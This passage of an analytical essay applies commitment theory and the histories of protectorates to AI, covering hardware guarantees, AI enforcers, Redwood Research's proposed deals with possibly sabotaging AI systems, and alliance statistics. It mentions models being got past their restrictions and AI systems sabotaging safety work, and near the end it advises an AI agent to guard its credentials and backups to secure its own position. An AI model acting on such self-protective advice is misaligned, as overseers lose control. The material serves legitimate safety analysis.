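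The type shift problem is that a restrained government may turn aggressive, and the weaker state can tolerate only so much of this risk. If it would lose 10 from a war and 100 from a betrayal, it should attack when it thinks the chance of such a shift is above 10 percent. Patell and Guest argue that this problem can also undermine a tied-hands promise. But a penalty of 50 for breaking the promise would also deter an aggressive successor, unless the successor had more than 50 to gain. The danger is therefore greatest when the weaker state relies on its rival's good character.

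These requirements are hard to meet if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, but easier to meet if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy its rivals. The overall risk is 12.5 percent, which is just enough to make the rival attack. Lowering the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way to 40 percent would reduce the overall risk to 10 percent, and the rival would no longer gain by attacking.

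Modest measures might hold the stronger agent to its word. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy, which is not binding but may show whether intentions are changing. They also propose appointing officials with a record of restraint, tightening oversight of secret weapons programmes and strengthening Congress's control over decisions to go to war. Laws giving Congress that control would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end sooner. Some of these measures could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that new weapons were coming.

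### Removing the means of attack

A promise needs no penalty if the stronger party cannot break it. Patell and Guest call such arrangements foreclosure guarantees. A country could ensure that its AI systems lack the abilities needed to destroy a rival, or that they refuse to use those abilities even when their operators ask.

One way to pursue the second goal is to require AI systems, in their model specifications, to respect other countries' sovereignty. A model specification is the document in which a developer sets out how its system should behave. Patell and Guest compare this to treaty-following AI, which would obey agreements such as the United Nations Charter. Writing the rule down would signal restraint even if people could get round it. It would guarantee restraint only if every American system followed the rule reliably, which nobody yet knows how to achieve. Users can often get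 models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse requests.

Rivals would also need to know that no secret data centre held another powerful system. Even a system that refused to attack might invent a technology that people could use to attack without it. The system might also help build a successor that lacked the same limits. The restraint would therefore have to pass to every successor, as with an entrant that can rewrite itself, and this would make the systems' goals harder to correct if the developer had made a mistake.

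Another approach is to build weapons that work only for defence, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987 as "active shields". A shield might fire only after detecting an attack. Such weapons would suit a protection bargain unusually well, because they could provide defence without making the weaker agent easier to attack. However, they would have to make up most of the stronger state's arsenal, and it would have to be impossible for their owner to trigger them with a fake attack or for an enemy to hide a real one. Geographical limits are simpler, since a missile that shuts down over a rival's territory needs only to detect its own location. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individuals rather than the state that owns the weapons.

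Automatic degradation would respond to a first strike by destroying or locking the attacker's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partial precedent. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic system would have to be very hard to trigger falsely, because an enemy that could forge evidence of a first strike could disarm its rival. But an override to prevent false triggers might also let the stronger state escape punishment.

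### Limits built into chips

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose enforcing limits on AI systems through the chips that run them. Each chip would have a second processor to check how the owner uses the chip, and a tamper-proof enclosure would protect both. The processor could prove claims about the chip's use while keeping other information private. It could also enforce rules chosen by the owner or jointly by a group of states.

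Rival states would have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs could each build their own checking processor, and the chip would lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had one too. This could help a weak state that belongs to neither bloc and cannot inspect the chips itself, because it would have to trust only that the blocs were not colluding. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the processors' outputs, which might be achieved by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

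Among other safeguards, Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, this would give a 63 percent chance of testing at least one. The chance would drop to 0.1 percent for a single tampered chip, and that chip may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Inspectors would also have to track chips without the added processor, since a state could stockpile those and ignore the rules.

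The same hardware could limit how fast a stronger state's AI grows, which is the kind of concession Chadefaux described. But the technology may take several years to develop, and its first versions may be less secure and able to enforce only simpler rules. A rule such as "never train a model above this size" is also much easier to build into a chip than "never harm the weaker agent".

### A jointly built enforcer

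Some writers argue that powerful AI could be the enforcer that rival states have always lacked. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes people who break them. Groups of states have occasionally created a similar power over themselves, as when the American states gave control of military force to a federal government. No world institution has been trusted enough to do this for rival great powers. These writers think rivals could instead give an AI system control of their weapons, along with rules it would follow indefinitely.

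Rivals might build this enforcer together, inspect each other's AI systems and hold the enforcer's weights in joint custody. They would need only enough trust in the arrangement to prefer it to war or defeat. Proponents expect small agreements to grow into wider ones, because any state that accepts a settlement would prefer to make it permanent. They also expect leaders to accept the advice of AI systems once those systems run much of their economies and armies.

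Critics reply that the same technology raises the stakes, so a state that is unsure of winning may attack before an enforcer exists, especially if its rival might take everything. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if AI improves cooperation faster than it increases the danger of waiting. Its proponents concede that faster change makes commitments harder, but say it also gives states more reason to negotiate. Neither side has shown which effect would be stronger.

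Any enforcer able to overpower the entrant could also overpower the weaker agent. In the running example, the weaker agent would still need to be at least 62 percent sure that it would not end up with 2, but it would now be doubting the enforcer instead of the entrant. That may be an improvement if the enforcer has one narrow job and several rivals have examined it, though a much weaker agent may be unable to examine the enforcer usefully. A bond requires less trust because its holder needs only enough power to destroy the bond, not to defeat the entrant.

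A lasting settlement can also preserve an unfair division. The terms are likely to reflect what each side could take by force when they sign. Before admission, the weaker agent in the running example can insist on at least 6 per period. Once the entrant is inside and strong, it needs to offer only slightly more than 2. With a discount factor of 0.85, permanently enforced terms would be worth 40 to the weaker agent if signed before admission and about 13 if signed after. The weaker agent therefore needs the enforcer to be in place before it admits the entrant. If AI systems served political leaders rather than whole populations, the leaders could also use a settlement to take everyone else's share and keep it.

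### Deals in which humans are the stronger party

Redwood Research proposes deals in which an AI company promises to pay an AI system, the weaker agent, for help in making later, more dangerous systems safe. The system has goals of its own and may be sabotaging the company's work, but it has little chance of taking control. It might help by showing how its goals differ from what its developers wanted, by no longer sabotaging safety research, or by reporting weaknesses in the company's security.

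An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot sue a company that fails to pay. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The company would donate money to it for that particular AI, and the AI and the trustees would decide how to spend it, as long as the use was harmless. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company. This would partly supply what Schelling called the power to make a promise, because trustees can make contracts and go to court.

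Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until society had safely adapted to advanced AI. By then, people might have better tools to check stored records for whether the AI had kept the agreement. The trustees would have to make sure the company preserved those records and the AI's weights. The AI could receive some payment earlier for help that people could check immediately, which would also build a record of kept promises.

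The delay makes the offer less attractive to an impatient AI. If its discount factor is 0.85, a payment of 100 in ten periods is worth only about 20 now, before any return on the investment. An AI that also thinks it has only a 25 percent chance of being paid would want four times as much, but Redwood Research warns that implausibly generous offers may seem dishonest. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because if it reveals its real goals and no deal follows, the company keeps the information and the AI will by default forget the conversation. Redwood Research thinks the company should promise to compensate the AI if this happens.

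This escrow is stronger than one between great powers because courts can still force a company to obey. But the law was not designed to bind trustees to an AI's interests, so the arrangement would depend heavily on choosing trustees who cared about the task. A company that became powerful enough to ignore the courts could also take the money back. One reader of Redwood Research's proposal also worries that an early AI might exaggerate the threat from its successor to get better terms.

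### Comparing the devices

| Device | What the weaker agent needs | What happens as the stronger party grows | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | An audience that will punish a breach | The stronger party may stop caring what others think | Yes |
| Bond or escrow | A holder beyond the stronger party's reach, and proof of any breach | The bond must grow with the gain from breaking the promise | Yes, for ordinary contracts |
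| Rules built into AI systems | A way to check every powerful system | Successors must keep the same rules | Written rules exist, but systems do not follow them reliably |
| Active shields | Access to inspect most of the stronger party's weapons | New weapons may lack the limits | Only simple weapon locks |
| Automatic degradation | A trigger that neither side can fake | The stronger party may replace the assets at risk | Only loose precedents, such as automatic sanctions |
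| Hardware limits | Trust in the chips' design and production | Hidden or newer chips may escape the rules | Some components exist, but no internationally trusted version |
| Jointly built enforcer | A say in its design before power shifts | It must stay stronger than the party it restrains | No |
| Foundation for an AI system | Some trust in the trustees and courts | The company may become able to ignore the law | As a proposal, built on existing kinds of institution |

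The older agent on the computing cluster could combine a bond with limited permissions. Neighbouring clusters could hold the newcomer's bond, and the newcomer could start with permission to block outside connections but not to change credentials or schedule jobs. It could then seize less, so a smaller bond would be enough. The older agent would need a way to stop the newcomer from widening its own permissions, and the neighbours would need evidence of any breach from a source the newcomer did not control.

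## What became of peoples and states that accepted a stronger protector?

Weak states made protection bargains long before the proposal to hold AI chips in escrow. They relied on treaties and on the soldiers, money and allies they still had after signing. Some lost everything they had hoped to protect, and others are independent countries today.

### Vattel's rules

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel set out rules that later judges applied to protection agreements. He wrote that a nation too weak to defend itself could secure protection by paying tribute, supplying troops or joining its protector's wars, and that it remained sovereign as long as it governed itself. In the work's first book, he followed Aristotle in saying that the stronger party to an unequal alliance gets more honour and the weaker one more assistance.

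A nation could also submit to a stronger one, on whatever conditions the two agreed. Vattel gave three Roman examples. The people of Latium kept their own laws and magistrates but depended on Rome in other matters. Capua gave up its sovereignty entirely and became subject to Rome. Other peoples received Roman citizenship and merged with the Roman state.

A protectorate, in the later sense of the word, most resembles the position of Latium. The protected state keeps some self-government but hands its defence, and usually its foreign affairs, to the protector. In an alliance, each state still conducts its own foreign policy. Annexation makes the weaker state's territory part of the stronger one, so no separate state remains to hold the protector to a treaty. Vattel argued that most of Rome's "friends and allies" had stopped being real states well before annexation, because they could not make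 war or alliances without Rome's permission.

His rules let the weaker nation end the bargain if the protector fails to keep either part of the guarantee. A protector that fails to defend the weaker nation loses all the rights it gained under the treaty, even if it did its best and was too weak. The weaker nation may then look for a better protector, as Lucerne did when it allied itself with three Swiss cantons after the dukes of Austria failed to protect it. The weaker nation may also treat the bargain as ended if the protector breaks its promise of restraint by taking more authority than the treaty allows.

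But a nation that stays silent while its protector encroaches will eventually lose its rights, unless it can show that violence or fear kept it quiet. Because the powerful are good at disguising their actions, Vattel advised weak nations to insist on a clause that cancels the treaty as soon as the protector claims any right the treaty does not grant.

A legal right to leave is useful only to a nation that can survive leaving. Lucerne could, because three cantons were willing to take it in. The weaker agent in the running example gets 6 per period on its own, but once a hostile entrant can hold it down to 2, a legal release from its promises doesn't make it any better off.

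### The Wampanoag and Plymouth

In March 1621, Massasoit, a leader of the Wampanoag in what is now southeastern Massachusetts, proposed peace to the English at Plymouth. An epidemic between 1615 and 1619 had killed up to 90 percent of the Wampanoag by some estimates, according to the Library of Congress' *The Treaty That Saved Plymouth Colony* (2017). The neighbouring Narragansett, whom the epidemic had spared, were trying to subject the survivors to their rule. The English were barely surviving, and 50 of the 102 people who had landed four months earlier were dead, but Massasoit knew how large and powerful English society was.

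Massasoit and the Plymouth colonists promised to help each other against unjust attack and to leave their weapons behind when they visited. Massasoit also promised that his people would not harm the colonists, and that he would hand over anyone who did. The English text contains no equally clear promise to hand over colonists. The two sides also had different ideas of what they had agreed. The English put their agreement in writing. Plimoth Patuxet Museums' *Plymouth/Pokanoket alliance* explains that the Wampanoag understood an alliance as a spoken agreement, which the parties maintained through gifts and regular renewals and which either could end.

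The peace lasted for the rest of Massasoit's life, about 40 years, while the balance of power reversed. By the 1670s, New England had 55,000 English inhabitants and barely 16,000 Native ones, according to Macmillan's *New England's Indian Wars*. ABC-CLIO gives a lower range of 36,000 to 45,000 for the non-Native population, still more than twice the Native one. The Narragansett had meanwhile shrunk from about 7,800 people to 5,000, according to the New England Historical Society's *Exactly How New England's Indian Population Was Decimated*. The Wampanoag therefore had less need of English help against the Narragansett, just as the English were becoming dangerous.

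Massasoit's son Metacom, known to the English as King Philip, met John Easton of Rhode Island in 1675. Easton's *Wampanoag Grievances against the Colonists of New England* reports that the Wampanoag recalled that Massasoit had been like a great man and the English like a little child. He had stopped other peoples from harming the colonists, taught them to plant corn and given them land. The Wampanoag said English courts now ignored 20 honest Native witnesses against a colonist but believed one dishonest witness against a Native defendant. They also said that English cattle ate their corn, and that if a leader would not sell land, the English recognised another who would.

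Colonial forces took Metacom's brother Wamsutta to Plymouth at gunpoint in 1662, and he died soon afterwards. In 1671 the Wampanoag handed over some weapons to calm English suspicions. They thought this was temporary, but the English claimed the Wampanoag had agreed to give up all their arms for good, and dropped the claim only in return for a promise of £100.

Easton proposed arbitration by a Native king and the governor of New York. The Wampanoag replied that all their previous arbitrators had been English, and Easton believed they would have accepted his plan if anyone had offered it earlier. When he urged them to disarm because the English were too strong, the Wampanoag answered that the English should treat them as they had treated the English when the Wampanoag were stronger. War broke out within about a week, lasted little more than a year, and ended Wampanoag political independence.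 The victors sold entire families into slavery abroad.

Pilgrim Hall Museum's *King Philip's War* stresses the loss of the personal bonds between the first leaders. The father of Josiah Winslow, Plymouth's governor in 1675, had been on good terms with the Wampanoag, but Josiah acquired land by dubious methods and treated their leaders with contempt. A friendlier governor might have delayed the war, but thousands of colonists would still have wanted land, and the Wampanoag could no longer punish them for taking it.

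### Awadh and the East India Company

The north Indian state of Awadh, which the British called Oudh, had a protector much stronger than itself from the start. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, defeated Awadh and its allies in 1764. It then offered what became known as a subsidiary alliance, in which the Company stationed troops in a state and the ruler paid for them. The troops were there to defend Awadh against powers such as the Marathas and the Afghans, but they also made it very hard for the ruler, the nawab, to defy the Company.

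Awadh's payments to the Company rose repeatedly. Governor-General Cornwallis said that the Company had practised "unjustifiable extortion" on Awadh for nine years, at 3.4 million rupees a year, according to a history quoted by the website Book Excerptise. Records at The National Archives list an agreement of March 1797 under which Awadh paid for two more regiments of cavalry, and a treaty of February 1798 that increased the subsidy again. Saadat Ali Khan, the nawab who signed the 1798 treaty, had no power to bargain because the Company's governor-general had crowned him a month earlier.

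The next governor-general, Richard Wellesley, wanted the nawab to disband most of his own army and pay for more British troops. Saadat Ali Khan resisted for a long time, but signed a treaty on 10 November 1801 (The National Archives, *Saadat Ali Khan, Nawab of Oudh*). He gave up half of his dominions in return for perpetual British protection (Mughal Library, *Nawab Saadat Ali Khan II*). He also had to govern the remaining half well and follow the Company's advice.

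Ceding land was much worse for Awadh than paying a subsidy. A ruler can threaten to stop paying a subsidy if the protector misbehaves, but Awadh could not take back the half of its territory it had ceded. Suppose the weaker agent in the running example hands over half of what produces its income of 10. It now keeps 5 under protection, having given up more than three times the original fee. If it leaves and the raider still takes 40 percent of whatever it finds, it keeps 3 instead of the 6 it would have kept before.

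The Company still found Awadh useful, and borrowed heavily from Saadat Ali Khan's successor in 1814 and 1815. In 1837 it signed a treaty with a later ruler, Muhammad Ali Shah, that would have let it administer badly governed districts without annexing them (Qatar Digital Library, *Treaty between the East India Company and the King of Oudh*). The Company's directors in London rejected the treaty, but its officials in India did not tell the king that the whole treaty was void. In 1856 Governor-General Dalhousie annexed all of Awadh, on the grounds that its rulers had broken their 1801 promise to govern well.

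Some of the complaints about misgovernment were true. But in 1817 the Company administrator Thomas Munro had warned that subsidiary alliances tended to make governments weak and oppressive. A ruler with British troops behind him no longer had to fear a revolt, which had been the usual check on bad rule. The Company's protection therefore helped produce the misgovernment that the Company later used to justify annexation. Awadh no longer had an army capable of resisting, and its last king left without a fight.

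A year later, Awadh became one of the main centres of the Indian rebellion of 1857. After suppressing the rebellion, Britain took over the Company's government of India and announced that it wanted no more territory there. The hundreds of remaining princely states benefited from this change of policy, but Awadh did not regain its independence.

### The Cherokee and the United States

The Cherokee needed protection mainly from citizens of the United States, the country that became their protector. They had sided with Britain in the American Revolutionary War, and settlers were moving onto their land in the Southeast. In the *Treaty with the Cherokee*, concluded at Hopewell in 1785 with Benjamin Hawkins and three other American commissioners, the Cherokee placed themselves under the protection of the United States "and of no other sovereign whosoever" and gave Congress the right to regulate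 their trade. In return, they could punish anyone who settled on their side of a new boundary, except some settlers already living between two rivers, whose case Congress would decide. They could also send a deputy to Congress.

Settlers ignored the boundary. In a proclamation preserved in the Papers of the War Department as *Public notification of legal boundary with Cherokee Nation*, Congress declared its "firm determination" to protect the Cherokee. Four years after Hopewell, Secretary of War Henry Knox told President Washington in *Deplorable Situation of the Cherokees* (1789) that frontier settlers had "entirely disregarded" the treaty. He estimated that the Cherokee had between 2,000 and 2,650 warriors. He also told Washington that the American commissioners sent to negotiate had no power to restore the old boundary.

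In 1791 the United States instead made a new treaty, *A Treaty of Peace and Friendship*, which Governor William Blount negotiated on the Holston river. The Cherokee ceded more land in return for goods and 1,000 dollars a year, soon raised to 1,500. The ethnographer James Mooney, in *Treaty of Holston*, notes that white settlers already fully occupied the ceded area. The United States "solemnly" guaranteed the rest of the Cherokee land. Because it had responded to a breach of its first guarantee by legalising the settlements and issuing a second guarantee, settlers had good reason to expect it to do the same again.

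The Cherokee also promised at Holston not to make treaties with any foreign power or individual American state, which took away an old source of leverage. In the Supreme Court's opinion in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice John Marshall recalled that Britain, France and Spain had once competed for Native allies with gifts and flattery, and that their conflicts "gave importance and security to the neighbouring nations". By 1831 the United States would have regarded any foreign attempt to form a political connection with the tribes as an act of hostility, according to another of Marshall's opinions, reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 3 (Indians)*.

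The United States had also made an incompatible promise to Georgia. Under the Compact of 1802, Georgia gave up its claims to western territory, and the federal government agreed to extinguish Native land rights within the state (Crepelle 2025, *Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases*). Federal officials assumed that the Cherokee would soon disappear or sell their land. Instead, the Cherokee built a prosperous farming economy, learned to read at three times the rate of their white neighbours and adopted a constitution in 1827. Their success infuriated Georgia, which declared Cherokee laws void and extended its own laws over their land.

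The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court held that it had no power to hear the case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign one. Justice Smith Thompson dissented, citing Vattel's rule that a weak state does not cease to be sovereign by accepting protection. Chief Justice Marshall adopted the same rule a year later, in a case brought by missionaries whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a licence. He wrote that "protection does not imply the destruction of the protected" and held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The case for Cherokee sovereignty was less simple than his opinion suggests, because Vattel had also denied that Rome's allies were real states once they could no longer deal with other nations. But the United States had guaranteed the Cherokee their land, whether or not they were sovereign.

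Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, he wrote to a general that the decision had "fell still born". The missionaries eventually accepted pardons. Jackson had the means to act against a state. When South Carolina refused to apply a federal tax law, he quickly got authority from Congress to send troops there, as Justice Stephen Breyer recalled in a lecture reported in Turtle Talk's *Justice Breyer and "The Yale Lectures"*. He later sent troops to Georgia to evict the Cherokee.

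Cherokee warriors helped Andrew Jackson win the battle that made him famous in 1814, but he showed them no gratitude as president. The legal basis for their removal was a treaty that a small Cherokee faction signed in 1835. The Senate ratified it by one vote, although 15,665 of about 16,000 Cherokee had signed a letter of protest. In 1838 General Winfield Scott arrived with 7,000 soldiers, and about a quarter of the Cherokee died on the forced march west.

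The shift in power made removal possible but not inevitable. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by 102 votes to 97, so three members could have defeated it by changing sides. In the second half of the twentieth century, the Supreme Court revived the principle of Marshall's ruling, and it became the tribes' strongest legal argument against state governments.

### Basutoland and Bechuanaland

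Two peoples in southern Africa accepted British protection against their neighbours and became independent in 1966. The first was the Basotho kingdom of Moshoeshoe I, now Lesotho. The Orange Free State, a republic of Boers (settlers of mainly Dutch descent), had seized much of the kingdom's best farmland in several wars. Moshoeshoe had asked for British protection for years, and in 1868, with his kingdom close to collapse, Britain annexed what was left of it as Basutoland, which made it legally a British possession rather than a protectorate. A settlement the next year let the Free State keep much of the farmland it had taken.

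Britain soon broke its promise of restraint. It handed Basutoland to its Cape Colony in 1871, and in 1880 the Cape government ordered the Basotho to give up their guns. Many refused and fought the colony to a stalemate in the Gun War. The Cape found the territory too expensive to hold, and Britain took it back in 1884. Britain then ruled largely through the chiefs, and white settlers could not own land there. The Basotho could not have defeated the British Empire, but they had kept enough military strength to make the Cape, a bad protector, give up control.

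The Tswana rulers to the north-west also feared the Boers, who had set up two small republics on Tswana land. Khama III, the most powerful of these rulers, asked for British protection as early as 1876. Britain agreed only in 1885, after Germany had claimed the coast to the west. Britain wanted to stop the Germans and the Boers from joining up and blocking its road into central Africa. It had little use for the dry country itself and spent as little as possible governing it.

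Britain divided the Tswana lands along the Molopo river. The north became the Bechuanaland Protectorate, which is now Botswana. The south, which had more settlers and was closer to the diamond mines at Kimberley, became a colony. Britain transferred it to the Cape in 1895, and it is now part of South Africa. The people on the two sides had much in common and came under British rule in the same year, so their outcomes probably differed more because of what the British wanted from the land than because of how the Tswana bargained.

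In 1895 Britain planned to hand over the north as well, to the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company. Khama and two other rulers travelled to London and toured the country, speaking in churches and to temperance societies. The British government agreed to leave most of their land under the Crown if they gave up a strip for a railway and collected a tax. A few months later, a failed raid on the Transvaal by the company's men embarrassed Britain and ended any prospect of a wider transfer.

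When Britain's southern African colonies formed a union in 1910, the law creating it provided for both territories to be transferred to it later. South African governments repeatedly asked for the transfer, but Britain had promised to consult the inhabitants first, and it became politically impossible as South Africa's racial policies became notorious. But in the 1950s Britain kept Khama's grandson Seretse, who later became Botswana's first president, out of Bechuanaland for several years. It did so largely to placate South Africa, which objected to his marriage to a white Englishwoman.

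### What separated the survivors from the absorbed

| Protected people | What the protector wanted from them | Rival protectors | Outside audience | Forces and money they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wampanoag | Help at first, then land | Few | Other colonies, too late | Warriors, but less and less land |
| Awadh | Revenue, troops and territory | None strong enough after 1801 | Critics in Britain | A small army and half the revenue |
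| Cherokee | Land for settlers | None after the early nineteenth century | Northern churches and the Supreme Court | A working government, but far fewer fighters |
| Basotho | A quiet frontier | The Cape and Britain, in effect | British missionaries and officials | Guns, mountains and their own chiefs |
| Northern Tswana | A road north | Germany and the Boers, whom they did not want | British churches and voters | Their own chiefs and most of their land |

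The protector's aims fit the outcomes best. Protectors that wanted land absorbed the first three peoples in the table, while Britain wanted little from the last two except to keep others out. Their poverty may have saved them, because the Boers had already taken the best Basotho land and prospectors found Botswana's large diamond deposits only in 1967, a year after independence.

Outside support was not enough by itself. The Cherokee had supporters in Congress and won in the Supreme Court, but their opponents wanted the land too badly. Khama's tour succeeded when the British government had much less to lose by giving way. Armed force did not save the Wampanoag either, though it helped the Basotho, whose opponent was a colony with a limited budget. These judgements are made with hindsight about only five peoples, and the factors overlap, since a protector that wants little also has less reason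 to disarm its dependants or drive away their outside supporters.

Timing seems to have mattered too. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the disappearance of states since 1816 in *State Death* (2007). About half of the states on a map from that year no longer exist, but disappearances have been rare since 1945, which Fazal attributes partly to a new norm against conquest. Basutoland and Bechuanaland only had to survive until that norm took hold. Fazal's figures do not show how often protectors kept their promises, because she counts a state as dead once it formally gives up control of its foreign policy, as protectorates usually do.

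Fazal also found that states between two rivals were especially likely to disappear, since each rival feared that the other would seize them first. Rivalry between strong powers helps a weak state that can play one off against the other, as Native nations did before American independence, but it is dangerous when each power would rather take the state than let the other have it.

Other protectorates ended in very different ways. Japan annexed Korea in 1910, five years after making it a protectorate. Tunisia and Morocco regained their independence from France in 1956, and the Persian Gulf states that Britain had protected became independent between 1961 and 1971. When Britain left India in 1947, more than 500 princely states were under its protection, and nearly all soon became part of India or Pakistan. Counting each princely state as a separate case would make it seem that protected states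 almost never survive, even though many of the others did.

### Who accepted protection

Peoples who accepted a protector were often desperate already, so accepting could have been the right decision even when the protector failed them. The Massachusetts, another people of New England, had fallen from about 20,000 to 750 by 1631, when they agreed to become Christians in return for military protection, according to the University of Texas' *New England in Comparative Perspective*. Moshoeshoe had lost most of his farmland. In the running example, a weaker agent that expects only 3 if it refuses should accept a protector that has a 20 percent chance of keeping its word. Four out of five such bargains would then fail, even though the weaker agent was right to accept each time.

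A list of protectorates leaves out states that were strong enough to refuse. In 1889 Ethiopia signed a treaty with Italy whose Italian version made Ethiopia a protectorate, while the Amharic version did not. Emperor Menelik II rejected the Italian reading, bought modern weapons and defeated Italy's army in 1896. Comparing Ethiopia with Awadh would make refusal look much safer than it was for a state without an army.

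Peoples who accepted a protector are best compared with similar peoples who refused, but few are similar enough. In 1878 the Zulu kingdom rejected a British ultimatum that would have dismantled its army. Britain invaded the next year and later annexed the kingdom. This does not prove that accepting would have gone better, because the British officials who wrote the ultimatum expected the Zulu to reject it.

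### What carries over to AI agents

The closest parallel to the Cherokee case on the computing cluster would be a newcomer whose operator also runs the intruders or sells them services. The older agent should therefore treat harm by the newcomer's associates as a breach of the guarantee. It should also ask whether the operator has promised the same machines to anyone else. A written promise from the newcomer would offer little protection if the operator, like the federal government in 1802, had already agreed to clear the cluster for another customer.

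Awadh's experience suggests that a weaker agent should compensate its protector in instalments and never give up the assets it would need to refuse later demands. For an AI agent, these include its credentials, its backups and its ability to admit other protectors. The agent could also turn Vattel's cancellation clause into software that withdraws the newcomer's access as soon as the newcomer uses a permission the agreement does not list. Eighteenth-century nations had no such automatic safeguard, but it would fail once the newcomer could rewrite the software. The agent should also record its objections to smaller breaches so that nobody later takes its silence for consent.

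The English in New England took about 50 years to outnumber their Native neighbours by two or three to one, so the Wampanoag had decades to notice the change, whereas an AI system can multiply in hours if it gets enough machines. Botswana and Lesotho could also wait for the politics of empire to change, but waiting is a poor strategy for an agent whose operator may replace it within months.

Peoples can survive the loss of their independence. The Cherokee Nation has a government in Oklahoma today, and the Wampanoag still live in Massachusetts. An AI agent that loses its machines may not survive unless someone has kept a copy and has a reason to run it. Khama could also appeal to churchgoers, who could put pressure on his protector. The older agent's human owner might complain on its behalf, but a public outcry is much less likely.

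The British government listened to Khama's hosts because they could vote. If humans are the weaker agent, they would have more supporters of their own kind, but those supporters would restrain an AI only while it still needed something from them.

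## How often do states honour promises to defend others?

Five protected peoples are too few to estimate how often protectors keep their promises. Alliances are far more common, and political scientists have counted how often states fought for an ally in wars where they had promised to. These counts mainly measure defence. They are little help in judging whether a protector will refrain from exploiting its partner, because it can take the partner's land or revenue without going to war against it.

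### Counting kept promises

The first statistical studies, in the 1980s, found that only about a quarter of states joined their allies' wars. But many treaties promise only consultation or cover only certain enemies. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1971, for example, the Southeast Asia treaty did not oblige the United States to help Pakistan, because the American commitment applied only to communist aggression.

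Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared what each state did with what it had promised. They found that states kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time in wars from 1816 to 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003, which lowered the rate to 50 percent.

Both studies examine a list of wars between states to determine which ones triggered the terms of an alliance. A state that promised defence kept its word if it fought on its partner's side, and broke it if it stayed out or fought for the enemy. A state that promised neutrality kept its word if it stayed out or joined its partner. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having fought if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle.

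Much of the difference between the two rates comes from the years after 1945. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives figures for defence pacts which imply that states kept 36 of 59 promises before 1945 but only 6 of 43 afterwards.

| Estimate | Period | Promises covered | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Several kinds | 74.5% |
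| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several kinds | 50% |
| The same data | 1816–2003 | Defence | 41% |
| The same data | 1816–1944 | Defence | 61% |
| The same data | 1945–2003 | Defence | 14% |

The most recent estimate is higher. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) report in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that members honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but that result depends on a few closely related cases. The rate also depends on whether researchers count alliances or individual members. If nine of an alliance's ten members fight, a researcher could record one broken alliance or nine kept promises out of ten.

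The requirement to fight also leaves out other kinds of help. In 1958 Communist China shelled islands held by Taiwan, which had a defence treaty with the United States. The US Navy escorted supply ships towards the islands, and Taiwan kept the islands. Yet in the data, the United States kept none of its promises between 1945 and 2003. Storm found only five tests of these promises, two of them in the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend. The treaty with Taiwan also may not have been a promise to fight. Like most American defence treaties of the period, it required each side only to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitutional processes.

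### Promises that nobody tests

A promise enters these statistics only if a war breaks out. According to Storm, more than half of the defence alliances active before 1945 were tested by war, but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003 were. NATO counts as untested in those years, even though its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attackers were not a state.

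The wars that break out are a biased sample, because an aggressor can choose a victim whose protector seems unlikely to defend it. Suppose 80 of 100 protectors would keep their word. If aggressors attack 5 percent of the states with reliable protectors and 40 percent of the others, protectors will keep four promises and break eight. The recorded rate of kept promises will be 33 percent, although 80 percent of the protectors were reliable.

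Some evidence suggests that aggressors do choose in this way. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* uses changes in an ally's military strength as a sign of weakened commitment, and finds that states with unreliable allies are especially likely to become targets. It also finds that their disputes are the least likely to escalate, which suggests a bias in the other direction. A state that knows its ally will not come may give in without a war, in which case the broken promise never enters the data. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, but in 1938 it agreed to let Germany take the country's border regions, and the Czechoslovak government gave them up without fighting.

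A promise may also go untested for reasons unrelated to deterrence. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better allies largely because they tend to be in peaceful surroundings, where nobody calls on them to keep their promises. The rates at which states honour their promises in war probably understate the average value of alliances, but a long peace does not show that any particular protector would have defended its ally.

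### What the weaker ally gives up

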